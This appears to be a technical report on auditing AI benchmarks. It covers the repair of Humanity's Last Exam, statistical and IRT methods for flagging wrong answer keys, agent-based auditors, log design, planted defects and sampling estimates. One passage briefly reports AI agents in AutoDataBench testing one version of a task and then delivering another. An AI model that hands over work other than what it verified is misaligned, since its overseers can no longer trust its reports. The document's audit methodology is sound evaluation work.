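Zhai and colleagues audited the benchmark's 2,500 items in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and internal experts then weighed these judgments together with several models' attempts at the problem. The internal experts accepted an item unchanged only if they had positive grounds for thinking that both the question and the answer were right. Agreement among the models wasn't enough. They verified 668 items in this stage.

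In the second stage, two independent expert teams proposed repairs to items that looked fixable. Models could suggest further repairs and check the results for consistency, but internal experts chose the final version. They made the smallest edit that would correct the item without changing what it was meant to test. They revised and certified 1,143 items this way. The remaining 689 stayed in the dataset, marked as uncertain, with notes on why and on the expertise needed to settle them.

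The team then tested models on the text-only items before and after the repairs. In the table, "repaired items" are those whose question or answer changed. The last column is an estimate for all the other items, calculated from the published scores. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All items | Repaired items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 48 |
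| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 24 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the repaired items, although DeepSeek gained 11.5 points overall. The ratio of these gains implies that the repaired items made up about 26% of the test. A model that got every other item right but matched the faulty versions only a fifth of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would have scored about 79% on the original exam. The score might have been lower still, because some of the uncertain items are probably defective too.

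Before the repairs, the models did much worse on the faulty items than on the rest. Afterwards, every model did better on them than on the rest, and Grok's score was nearly twice as high. Many of these questions were apparently not very hard, and may have passed the original filter because their keys were wrong. The uncertain items may also be lowering the scores in the last column. Another possibility is that the models' suggestions influenced the repairs and made the new keys easier for models to match. But the experts made the final decisions, and Qwen3-Max, made by the company that carried out the audit, gained no more than most of the others. A model also audited the repaired items, but it may make the same mistakes as the models that suggested repairs, so its audit doesn't rule this effect out.

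Repairing a quarter of the test changed scores by about 10 points but barely changed the overall ranking. The repairs only separated Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which had been tied. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Balepur and colleagues found, however, that flaws in how questions are written can shift rankings on other benchmarks.

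The defects had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. When an item's answer key is wrong, a confident, correct answer is counted as a confident error. On the repaired items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created HLE, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on the original or on Zhai and colleagues' version, because the three have different questions and defect rates.

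## Finding defective items in a finished dataset

Zhai and colleagues needed teams of experts to check Humanity's Last Exam item by item, which few users of a benchmark can afford. Users also rarely have the drafts, flags and edits behind a published item. Two cheaper kinds of audit start from the finished dataset and pick out items for people to check. One uses odd patterns in many models' right and wrong answers. The other uses AI models to read each item along with its files and scoring code.

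### Items that weak models pass and strong models fail

Suppose six models answer four sound items and a version of Maya's problem that includes the price list with the free-pen offer. The right answer is $8, but the key is $6. Models A, B and C account for the offer and answer $8, which is marked wrong. Models D, E and F don't account for it, answer $6 and get the point. In the table, 1 means the answer matches the key and 0 means it doesn't.

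| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Maya's change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses three statistics to find items like Maya's. The simplest, the item-total correlation, compares models' results on one item with their total scores. The models that match the key on Maya's problem have an average total of 1.67, and those that don't have an average of 3.33. The correlation for her item is −0.75, while for each of the other items it is +0.75.

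The second statistic, the tetrachoric correlation, compares two items. It treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of a hidden, normally distributed quantity that either passes a threshold or doesn't, and estimates how strongly the two hidden quantities correlate. If half the models get each item right, as in the table, the correlation is

sin(2π(a − 1/4))

where a is the share of models that get both right. Only model D gets both item 3 and Maya's problem right, so a is 1/6 and the correlation is −0.5. Averaged over the four other items, the correlation for Maya's problem is −0.75. The same average is +0.25 for each of the sound items.

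The third is the scalability coefficient. It adds up an item's covariances with all the other items and compares the sum with the variation expected by chance:

Z = √(n − 1) × Σ Cov(X, Y) / √(Σ Var(X) Var(Y))

Here n is the number of models, X stands for the results on the item, and the sums run over the results Y on every other item. Z is −2.98 for Maya's problem and 0.75 for each of the others.

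Truong and colleagues derive the expected signs of the correlations between items from the common practice of reporting one average score per model. They show that if this score captures all the information a benchmark gives about a model's ability, the chance of a right answer depends only on that ability and the item's difficulty. A model that gets one item right is then probably more able, and so more likely to get another right. No correlation should therefore be negative, except by chance.

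If an item were missing its diagram and every model had to guess, its correlations would be close to 0, unlike those of Maya's item. A weak correlation is therefore also a reason to check an item, though a less urgent one.

Sound items can also have negative correlations if a benchmark measures more than one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analysed eight safety benchmarks with 192 models and found three separate factors, including how strictly a model refuses requests and how truthful it is. In a test that mostly rewards refusals, a sound question about truthfulness could look defective.

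### What experts found among the flagged items

Truong and colleagues applied the tetrachoric correlation to nine benchmarks, using the results of 40 to 91 models on each. For most of the benchmarks, people with relevant expertise checked the 50 most suspicious items. These reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and a psychologist who specialises in maths tests. The highest rate of clear defects across the nine benchmarks was 84% (42 of 50 items), so a builder should expect a lower rate on a new dataset.

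In one slang-filled item from a safety benchmark, "bird" meant a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better. In a Thai exam question, the correct answer was seven, but text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as three, so none of the options was correct.

Some faults were in the scoring and would have been hard to find by reading the item. In a GSM8K problem about what Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices in that format. In a separate check of 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and 93% of the faults were in the scoring.

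The researchers also tested how many known defects the statistics find. An earlier team had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. All three statistics ranked many of these near the top, but each missed some, and they didn't all miss the same ones. The expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier team had missed.

The method works better with more models and more varied ones. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They could take model results from a public leaderboard, but no such results exist for a newly generated benchmark, so its builder would have to collect and score 60,000 answers to test 1,000 items on 60 models.

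### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from human testing. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate each test taker's ability and the properties of each item. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with four parameters per item, in which a model's chance of matching the key is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. The function σ rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, so a very weak model has a chance close to c and a very strong one has a chance close to d.

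For a sound question with four options, c might be 0.25 and d should be near 1. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of −2 has a 34% chance of matching the key, and a model with an ability of 2 has a 91% chance. If the key is a wrong answer that weak models tend to choose, c might be 0.8 and d might be 0. With the same a and b, the weak model then has a 70% chance of matching the key and the strong model has a 10% chance.

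Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. They measure each fit by its average log-likelihood, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and lower for a worse one. An item's suspicion score is its average log-likelihood with d = 0 minus its average log-likelihood with d = 1. A positive score means the models' results on the item fit better with a curve on which the strongest models never match the key.

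The table of six models gives an example. Land and Bikel first estimate abilities from items that follow the general pattern, which excludes Maya's problem. On the remaining four items, C did better than D, E and F. With d = 0, a curve that drops from 1 to 0 between the abilities of those three models and that of C predicts all six results on Maya's problem perfectly, so the log-likelihood is 0. With d = 1, the curve can't fall, and its best fit gives every model a 50% chance. The log-likelihood is then ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the suspicion score is +0.69. Item 1 has the opposite pattern and a score of −0.69.

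### How many errors the IRT audit found and missed

Land and Bikel ran this audit on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Three of the benchmarks contain factual multiple-choice questions. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which each item has a prompt, two or more responses, and an answer key that identifies the best one.

Checking every key by hand would have taken too long, so GPT-5.4 judged them after reading strong models' arguments for and against each one. It judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to have wrong keys, excluding those it classed as a matter of taste. It judged 81% of all 874 items with a positive suspicion score to be either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

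These figures suggest that the audit missed roughly two fifths of the bad items, even though it was right about almost all of the top 200. The 874 flagged items include about 710 bad ones, and 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items, or about 550 more, are also bad.

Both figures depend on GPT-5.4, which may agree with other strong models when they share a mistake. In the earlier audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, where GPT-5.4 checked authoritative sources, only about a quarter of the flagged keys were wrong. The two audits aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to check flagged keys against sources as well as against models' arguments. Land and Bikel themselves reviewed the items with the highest suspicion scores, except those in one expert-written benchmark. They found that GPT-5.4 had identified many real errors but had sometimes defended a key when either answer was acceptable.

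The exception was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answer keys Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. The audit flagged 6 of its 165 questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong ones agreed on a convincing wrong answer. A wrong key can produce the same pattern, so the results alone can't distinguish a faulty item from a valid but difficult one. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for review. A loop that sent them straight to a corrector could spoil some of its best questions.

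Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the key is much simpler and did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 items wrong. The advantage of IRT also shrank with fewer models. With 15 models, both methods were right about 85% of their top 100 items, and with 7 the simple method did slightly better. Another reason for caution about IRT is that AI benchmarks typically have fewer test takers and far more items than the human exams its standard tools were developed for (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*). A builder with results from only a dozen models can reasonably start with the simple ranking.

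### Errors copied from one benchmark to the next

Land and Bikel traced many wrong keys to older datasets. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key is 150 because the original solution counted only one apple a day for Nancy. A later multiple-choice version kept 150 as the key and omitted 240 from the options.

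Converting a problem to multiple choice can also introduce an error. The correct answer to a calculus problem about prey dropped by a hawk was 209.1 metres. When MMLU-Pro turned it into a question with ten options, the answer key became 198.7, although 209.1 was also an option. JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers, then copied the wrong key. In one of its items, a judge is scored as correct for preferring an answer of 198.7 to one of 202.7, even though both are wrong.

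A builder who uses an existing benchmark as source material can start with items that were defective before the generator wrote anything. Creating variants multiplies the errors. RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, has three versions of each response in different styles, so a single mistake can affect several items. Land and Bikel found four items in which the preferred response miscopied the same fraction.

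RM-Bench is also the dataset in this audit that most resembles a loop-built one. For its chat items, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response, a model inserted factual errors to produce the worse one, and people checked the results. The hardest version pairs a very short preferred response with a long, detailed one that contains the errors. The audit flagged 32% of these items, compared with less than 1% of the multiple-choice questions based on GSM8K.

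Many of the flagged answer keys matched the rule used to construct the item but not what the prompt asked for. One prompt asked for a recipe, and the response marked as better was a single sentence describing the dish, while the one marked as worse gave the ingredients and steps. In other items, the inserted error had no real effect, so the two responses were equally good. Answer keys based on planted errors can therefore be unreliable, even when people have reviewed them.

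The same results can identify models that match wrong keys unusually often. On suspicious preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it towards them. Builders of a generated benchmark could make the same comparison for models related to the generator.

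### Agents that inspect the item and its files

A response pattern can show that an item is suspicious but not what is wrong with it. Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker can identify flaws in the text of multiple-choice questions, but many newer benchmarks also have data files, software environments and test programs. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit to check all of these (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026).

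Its first agent downloads a benchmark and records where to find each task's instructions, reference answer, tests and other files. A second agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, opens the files and looks for three kinds of defect:

- Instruction defects leave out or obscure something a solver needs. For example, a task says to sort records, but the tests accept only an order that it never mentions.
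- Environment defects make the task impossible to do as described, such as an instruction to use a program that isn't installed.
- Evaluation defects include wrong answer keys and faulty tests, such as one that rejects a correct output because it lacks a final line break.

For each defect, the agent cites the relevant file, explains the problem and suggests a fix. It also rates the severity by judging whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could write a solution that passes the tests. A defect is minor if an expert could work out what the task requires, and major if even an expert couldn't. A clear but very hard task has no defect on this scale.

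Wang and colleagues ran the system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major defects in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major defects ranged from 13% in maths to 42% in safety. People then checked a sample of the findings.

| Findings checked | Number | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from 12 widely used benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
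| Minor, from the same 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, from SWE-bench Verified, with records of agents' attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

None of the 12 benchmarks was specifically about medicine or safety, the two areas where the system reported the most defects, so the confirmation rates can't be used to correct the overall figure of 25.7%.

The researchers compared the audit's findings with repairs the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently, to see what the audit missed. The findings fully matched 14 of the 21 problems the maintainers had fixed and partly matched another 3. The audit also reported defects in 11 tasks the maintainers hadn't changed. The researchers checked 11 findings from 7 of those tasks and fully confirmed 8.

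The system seems to have missed more defects on SWE-bench Verified when it read only the task files. It reported major defects in 21 of the 500 tasks and minor ones in 36. OpenAI's audit had found tests that reject correct solutions in about 16% of the benchmark, or roughly 80 tasks. Even if all 21 tasks with major defects were among those 80, the system failed to flag the other 59 or so as having major defects.

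The system can also read records of agents attempting the tasks, which show problems that appear only when the code runs. Using these records raised the share of tasks flagged for major defects by about 8.5 percentage points on average across eight benchmarks. But an auditor that sees a failed attempt may blame the task for the agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the extra flags weren't limited to tasks the agents had failed.

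An audit without these records costs about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. At that price, a builder can audit a whole dataset and have experts review only the findings.

### One prompt or several models

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a simpler system called BenchGuard. Its main check gives a model one prompt per task, containing the instructions, the reference program, the scoring script and the environment settings. The model checks each in turn and looks for contradictions between them. BenchGuard sorts defects into 14 subcategories. Its main categories are much the same as those in Auto Benchmark Audit, except that errors in the reference solution have their own category.

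In the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers then confirmed. Nine subject experts had helped to review the tasks before release. One defective task required a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a text code for chemical structures, but the scoring script checked for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

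BenchGuard helped to find those 12 defects, so they can't show how many others it missed. A second test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully matched 13 of them. Five models together matched 20, for less than $15 in total. Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues ran on the same tasks with Opus 4.6, matched 15. Combining models helped more in this test than the more elaborate agent did.

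Using more models also produced more findings to review. The five models reported 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and 272 didn't match an expert correction. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* reports that checking all 272 took under an hour, and it considers 24 of them strong signs of a defect. These 24 fell into five groups of related problems. In one task, the reference program removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this, but the experts hadn't corrected it.

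### Auditing a dataset that a loop built

Most of this evidence comes from human-written benchmarks. Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for model-built ones, and RM-Bench is only a partial substitute. A loop's finished dataset may be harder to audit because its diagnoser has already removed the defects a model can easily find.

The errors that remain are more likely to be ones that many models make. If all six models in the table failed to account for the free pen, they would all match the key of $6. The item would look easy and sound, and its results could not be correlated with anything because they would not vary. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so adding strong models to the panel may not help much. Repeating the audit when new models come out may help more, because the item will start to look suspicious once the strongest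 models account for the free pen.

Items that every model fails also have no variation, but they are easy to list. Land and Bikel's method excluded 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the key. They read these items and judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other 5 a matter of taste. A builder should check such items first, even though the statistics can't rank them.

When many items share a fault, the audit can flag sound items instead of defective ones. Suppose the dataset contains item 1 and four copies of Maya's problem with different names and the same wrong key. Item 1 then has a tetrachoric correlation of −1 with each copy, while the copies correlate perfectly with each other, so the audit would flag item 1, the only sound item. Planetarium's template errors show that this could happen in a real dataset. One safeguard is to estimate the models' abilities from other,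 trusted benchmarks.

A model that reads the items is more likely to notice errors like Planetarium's, which look wrong even in a single item. Auditing agents should also be good at finding partial edits, such as a changed price with an old answer key, because they compare the parts of an item.

They are less likely to find a mistake that affects the whole item, as in Ebrahim's example, where the program and the tests share it. An auditor that misread the task in the same way would pass the item. Jin and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own wrong answers, so the model that wrote or checked a dataset is a poor choice to audit it.

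Even when the auditor is a model from another company, it helps to give it evidence that the loop didn't use, such as the original source or an independent calculation. People still have to check a random sample of the items that weren't flagged to estimate their defect rate, because neither a ranked list nor an agent's report provides it.

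## Auditing the loop through its edits, planted defects and human samples

If the loop saved its records, its builder can look up how a published item went wrong, while an outside auditor has to guess. The builder can also run items with known defects through the loop and sample the finished items according to how often the loop edited them.

### What to record

With a complete log, an auditor could see how a loop produced the version of Maya's problem with an ambiguous notebook price and a patched option D.

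| Step | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The generator drafts the item | Version 1 |
| 2 | The diagnoser fails version 1 because the question is wordy | No new version |
| 3 | The corrector deletes "each" | Version 2 |
| 4 | The diagnoser fails version 2 because option D is also defensible | No new version |
| 5 | The corrector changes option D from $14 to $16 | Version 3 |
| 6 | The diagnoser passes version 3 | Version 3 enters the dataset |

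Someone who sees only version 3 may try to patch it again. The log shows that the problem began with a false alarm at step 2, so the right fix is to restore version 1.

The log needs the full text of every version, including edits that the acceptance rule rejected. It also needs the verdicts on items that passed, because nobody can calculate the diagnoser's false-alarm rate without them. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes how a model for industrial purchasing was trained, lists what a correction step should record, including the diagnosed issue, the model's confidence in it, the threshold for acting, the evidence for the correction, the exact change, and the consistency checks that followed. The paper states that it hasn't established these links for the example cases it prints.

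*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) logs the model, its settings, and hashes of the prompt, inputs and response for each model call. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. A builder can publish the hashes, keep the test items private, and later prove which prompt produced which item. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds human decisions to the record, such as who approved a release and which data sources got an exception.

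Hashes also guard against publishing a different version of an item from the one tested. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write training tasks and test them on another model. They found that all five agents sometimes tested one version of a task and then delivered another. If each verdict includes the hash of the text it applies to, a program can confirm that the published version is the one that passed.

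The log should also distinguish a failed item from a failed check. In AutoDataBench, a judge once marked all five of a task's required behaviours as present but used the wrong field name, and the software recorded a score of zero. The team now rejects any verdict in the wrong format and reruns the judge. In a repair loop, a formatting error like this could cause the corrector to rewrite a sound item.

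### Comparing versions

In the earlier example, the loop edited 170 of the 1,000 drafts. If people judged the first and last version of each edited item, they would get this table.

| | Sound after editing | Defective after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound before | 81 | 9 |
| Defective before | 60 | 20 |

The loop repaired 60 defective items, introduced defects into 9 sound ones, and changed the text of another 101 without changing whether they were defective. The totals (80 defective items before, 29 after) show only the net change.

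Judging 170 pairs takes time, so a builder might start with 40, showing reviewers the two versions in random order without saying which is newer. Suppose the reviewers find 12 repairs and 3 regressions. The exact McNemar test, which Vaccarino and colleagues use to compare methods item by item, uses only the 15 items that changed status. If edits were as likely to break an item as to fix it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the edits probably help. With 7 repairs and 3 regressions, the probability is 34%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

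Programs can do part of the comparison, for example by listing every edit that changed a number in the question but left the answer key and rationale unchanged.

*Benchmarks as Software* gives a breakdown of this kind for the 28 repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each task, it records whether the change affected the instructions, the environment, the reference solution, the tests or the resource limits. The auditing agents can only propose changes, and a maintainer reviews them before they take effect.

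Comparing model scores on the two versions is less conclusive, because a repair can move the pass rate in either direction, and a bad edit that makes a test too lenient would also raise it. After the maintainers repaired the tests of one task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. After they repaired another task, it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old test had accepted wrong outputs when a broken environment left it with nothing to compare them against.

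Fixes to the pipeline's own code need auditing too. *Auditing the Audit* lists five kinds of failure in its authors' benchmark audit. They introduced one of these while repairing the others, and noticed it only because they inspected the detailed results after a rerun.

### Planting defects in sound items

Comparing versions requires people to decide which items were defective. When the builder plants the defects, they know in advance which items contain them. These examples use the multiple-choice version of Maya's problem.

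| Change | What it tests | What the loop should do |
|---|---|---|
| The key changes from B to C | Wrong key | Restore B |
| The question loses "each" | Ambiguity | Restore the word |
| The pen's price changes to $4, but the key doesn't | Contradiction between parts | Change the key to A or restore the price |
| The scoring program rejects "B." with a full stop | Faulty scoring | Correct the program |
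| Maya becomes Lena throughout | Control with a harmless edit | Leave the item alone |
| No change | Control | Leave the item alone |

The starting items must be sound before defects are planted in them. Yu and Luo first recomputed every CLadder training label with their causal engine and dropped the 163 questions, out of 7,126, whose labels contradicted the text or couldn't be determined. They then planted each of five defect types in 6% of the questions to compare sensitivity by type, which ranged from about half to 86% for CaDO. They kept a change to a premise or question only if the engine confirmed that it changed the right answer, because some of the planted defects would otherwise have been harmless.

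*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants contradictions in scientific manuscripts. In one example, the results report a 2.25× speed-up, but the altered text elsewhere claims 2.5×. Such defects imitate partial edits well.

In an audit with planted defects, defect-free controls matter as much as the defects. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, tested the checks on AI-written analysis code, not benchmark items, with 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free changes as controls. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects and none of the controls. A reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then stopped 46 of the remaining 47 defects, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls. Most of its objections to the controls were to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests, so they were not simply false alarms,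 but a loop would still have sent all 40 controls for rewriting.

Precision measured on a planted set doesn't carry over to real drafts, because the planted set has a higher share of defects. Of the reviewing model's 86 rejections, 53% were of defective changes. At the same error rates, precision would fall to 16% if only 10% of items were defective.

Zhou also checked whether each rejection named the planted defect, which matters in a loop because the corrector acts on the diagnosis. Of the 46 rejections, 44 did. Zhou also reran the test with parts of the system switched off. Without the reviewing model, 46 defects got through. Without either of two automatic checks, none did, because the reviewing model caught what those checks had been catching. It also rejected the one defect it had let through before, although nothing in that package had changed. One run per item is therefore not enough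 to measure an unstable diagnoser.

Eleven of Zhou's planted defects came from objections that the reviewing model had raised to earlier code. That makes them realistic, but they may overstate the model's ability to find defects, since it had already found errors like these. *CatchBench* (2026) sets stricter conditions for planted faults in the records of AI agents. The faults must correspond to failures that really happened, a simple program must not be able to spot them from traces left by the planting, and people must confirm a sample. *CatchBench* reports that neither of its own two sets of planted faults meets all these conditions.

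Another option is to collect real faults. *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 221 cases drawn from problems that users and maintainers had reported on eight dataset platforms. The best agent at the time found about 30% of them without hints and 78% with the most specific hints, though those models are now old. Reported faults include only those that somebody noticed, but they avoid the artificial look of planted errors.

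The diagnoser must not know how many defects to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) scored models on how closely the number of errors they reported matched the true number. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the prompt stated the true number, but a measure of whether it had found the right errors stayed at 0.20.

The builder should run the planted items through the whole loop, not just the diagnoser, and count how many defects the loop fixes, removes or leaves, and how many controls it breaks. These counts supply all the rates in the break-even formula, but the rates are rough unless the test is large. If a diagnoser finds 40 of 50 planted defects, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The builder also needs a separate list of the planted items to remove them before release.

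### Sampling the finished items

Planted defects show what a loop can catch, but estimating how many defects are in the finished dataset requires people to inspect a random sample, including items that nothing flagged. When *Benchmarks as Software* applied its audit to 34 randomly chosen tasks from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, the audit flagged 14, and the Harbor-Index team confirmed 12 of these. The team also read the other 20 and found defects that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

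Sampling items separately by number of edits is a good use of limited auditing time. *ProReviewer* (2026), a system that reviews papers and logs its evidence, gives some support for this. When people checked its log against the papers, errors in updated entries were concentrated in those the system had revised repeatedly.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, and reviewers inspect 100 from each of three groups.

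| Edits | Items | Sampled | Defects found | Estimated defects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 100 | 2 | 12 |
| One | 300 | 100 | 6 | 18 |
| Two or more | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15 |

The estimate is 45 defects, or 4.5%. Dividing the 23 defects found by the 300 items inspected would give 7.7%, which is too high because heavily edited items are overrepresented in the sample. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives the same warning about a set of 500 translations enriched for diagnosis. It reports errors in 190 of them, but that 38% is not an estimate for all the translations.

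The sampling variance of the total is the sum over the groups of

N²(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

where N is the size of the group, n the number sampled and p the share found defective. This comes to about 59 for the unedited items, 34 for those edited once, and 0 for the last group, because the reviewers inspected all of it. The standard error is √93.6, or about 9.7, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 26 to 64 defects. Even this is a little optimistic, since the approximation is poor when a sample contains only two defects. An exact calculation for the unedited group allows a defect rate of up to about 7%, or around 40 items in that group alone.

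A simple random sample of 300 would estimate the overall rate almost as precisely, but it would include only about 30 of the most edited items, so the builder would learn much less about where the defects are. In the example, dropping the 23 items known to be defective would leave an estimated 22 defective items among the remaining 977 (2.3%).

If reviewers find no defects in n randomly sampled items, the defect rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1% takes a clean sample of about 300.

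All these figures depend on the reviewers recognising a defect when they see one, which can be tested by mixing planted defects into their sample. If they find only 80% of the planted defects, the estimate of 45 rises to about 56. Replacing the reviewers with models can instead make the estimate too high. On the 500 translations, a panel of models caught 97.4% of the errors that the author had marked, but only 64.5% of its flags were right. It must have flagged about 290 translations, compared with the author's 190.

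### Estimating what two auditors missed

Two auditors working separately provide a different estimate of how many defects remain. Suppose one finds 30 defects and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The first auditor found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first auditor also found 75% of all the defects, the total would be 30 / 0.75 = 40. Together the two found 36, so 4 would remain undetected.

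Biologists use the same method to count animals, and software inspectors have long used it to estimate remaining bugs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version that behaves better with small numbers, called the Chapman estimate:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each auditor and m is the number found by both. Here it gives 39.8. Its standard error is about 2.8, so the number unseen could be anything from 0 to about 9.

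False alarms raise the estimate. If the second auditor also reported 8 sound items as defective, the simple calculation would give 30 × 32 / 18, or about 53 defects. Someone therefore has to confirm the findings before counting them.

When both auditors miss the same kinds of defect, the estimate is too low, and this can't be detected from the counts. Suppose the dataset really has 60 defects, and both auditors overlook 20 of them because they are like the free pen. If they search the other 40 independently, one may still find 30 and the other 24, with 18 in common. The estimate is again 40, which implies that 4 defects remain unseen, when there are actually 24. Two models that tend to make the same mistakes will have this problem. The estimate is best read as a minimum, unless the auditors specialise in different kinds of defect, which reduces the overlap and can make the estimate too high.

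The two lists must also be compiled independently. An earlier audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had corrected the instructions of 11 tasks, and the later audit included all 11 in its list of 28. The formula then gives 11 × 28 / 11 = 28, which implies that no defects were missed, but the lists overlap because the later one copied the earlier one. In the same project, two coding agents classified all 89 tasks and agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.80), though the paper points out that this measures consistency, not correctness. Measured against a final list of repairs that the workflow had helped produce, the workflow's precision was 57% and its recall 71%.

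A builder can keep auditors independent by hiding their findings from each other. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of software bugs, uses an auditing model that isn't shown earlier verdicts. The model can drop a record only if it cites acceptable evidence, which excludes the message that accompanied the original bug fix.

### What two recent benchmarks report

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes 900 tasks that test how groups of AI agents lose or distort information. People wrote 39 of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash drafted the other 861. A validating prompt checked each draft and sent it back for revision if it failed. The pipeline discarded drafts that still failed after five rounds. A program then checked the structure of the remaining drafts, including the required fields, description length and links between agents.

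Two people from a pool of seven then reviewed each task without knowing who or what had written it, and both had to accept it. This is much more human checking than most loops get, although all seven had helped write the paper. About 10% of the tasks needed correction, most often because of missing fields or inconsistent links between agents. The program was supposed to catch such faults, so it seems to have missed some.

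The paper doesn't report how many drafts the pipeline discarded, or how often the two reviewers disagreed about accepting a task. It reports a kappa of 0.739 between two people, but this measures their agreement on whether agents' replies broke a rule or repeated a false claim. If the team published each reviewer's findings, others could use the two-auditor method to estimate how many defects both had missed.

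Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, used GPT-6 Sol to audit AgingBench, which tests how well agents remember facts over many conversations. A program builds the conversations and computes the answer keys from prepared content. The model read the relevant parts of each history and judged whether a careful reader would give exactly the keyed answer. It flagged 100 of 2,667 questions (3.7%), with rates from 2% to 7% across the six scenarios.

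No human check of these flags is reported, so 3.7% is a flag rate, not a defect rate. If q is the flag rate, s the auditor's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the defect rate is

d = (q − f) / (s − f)

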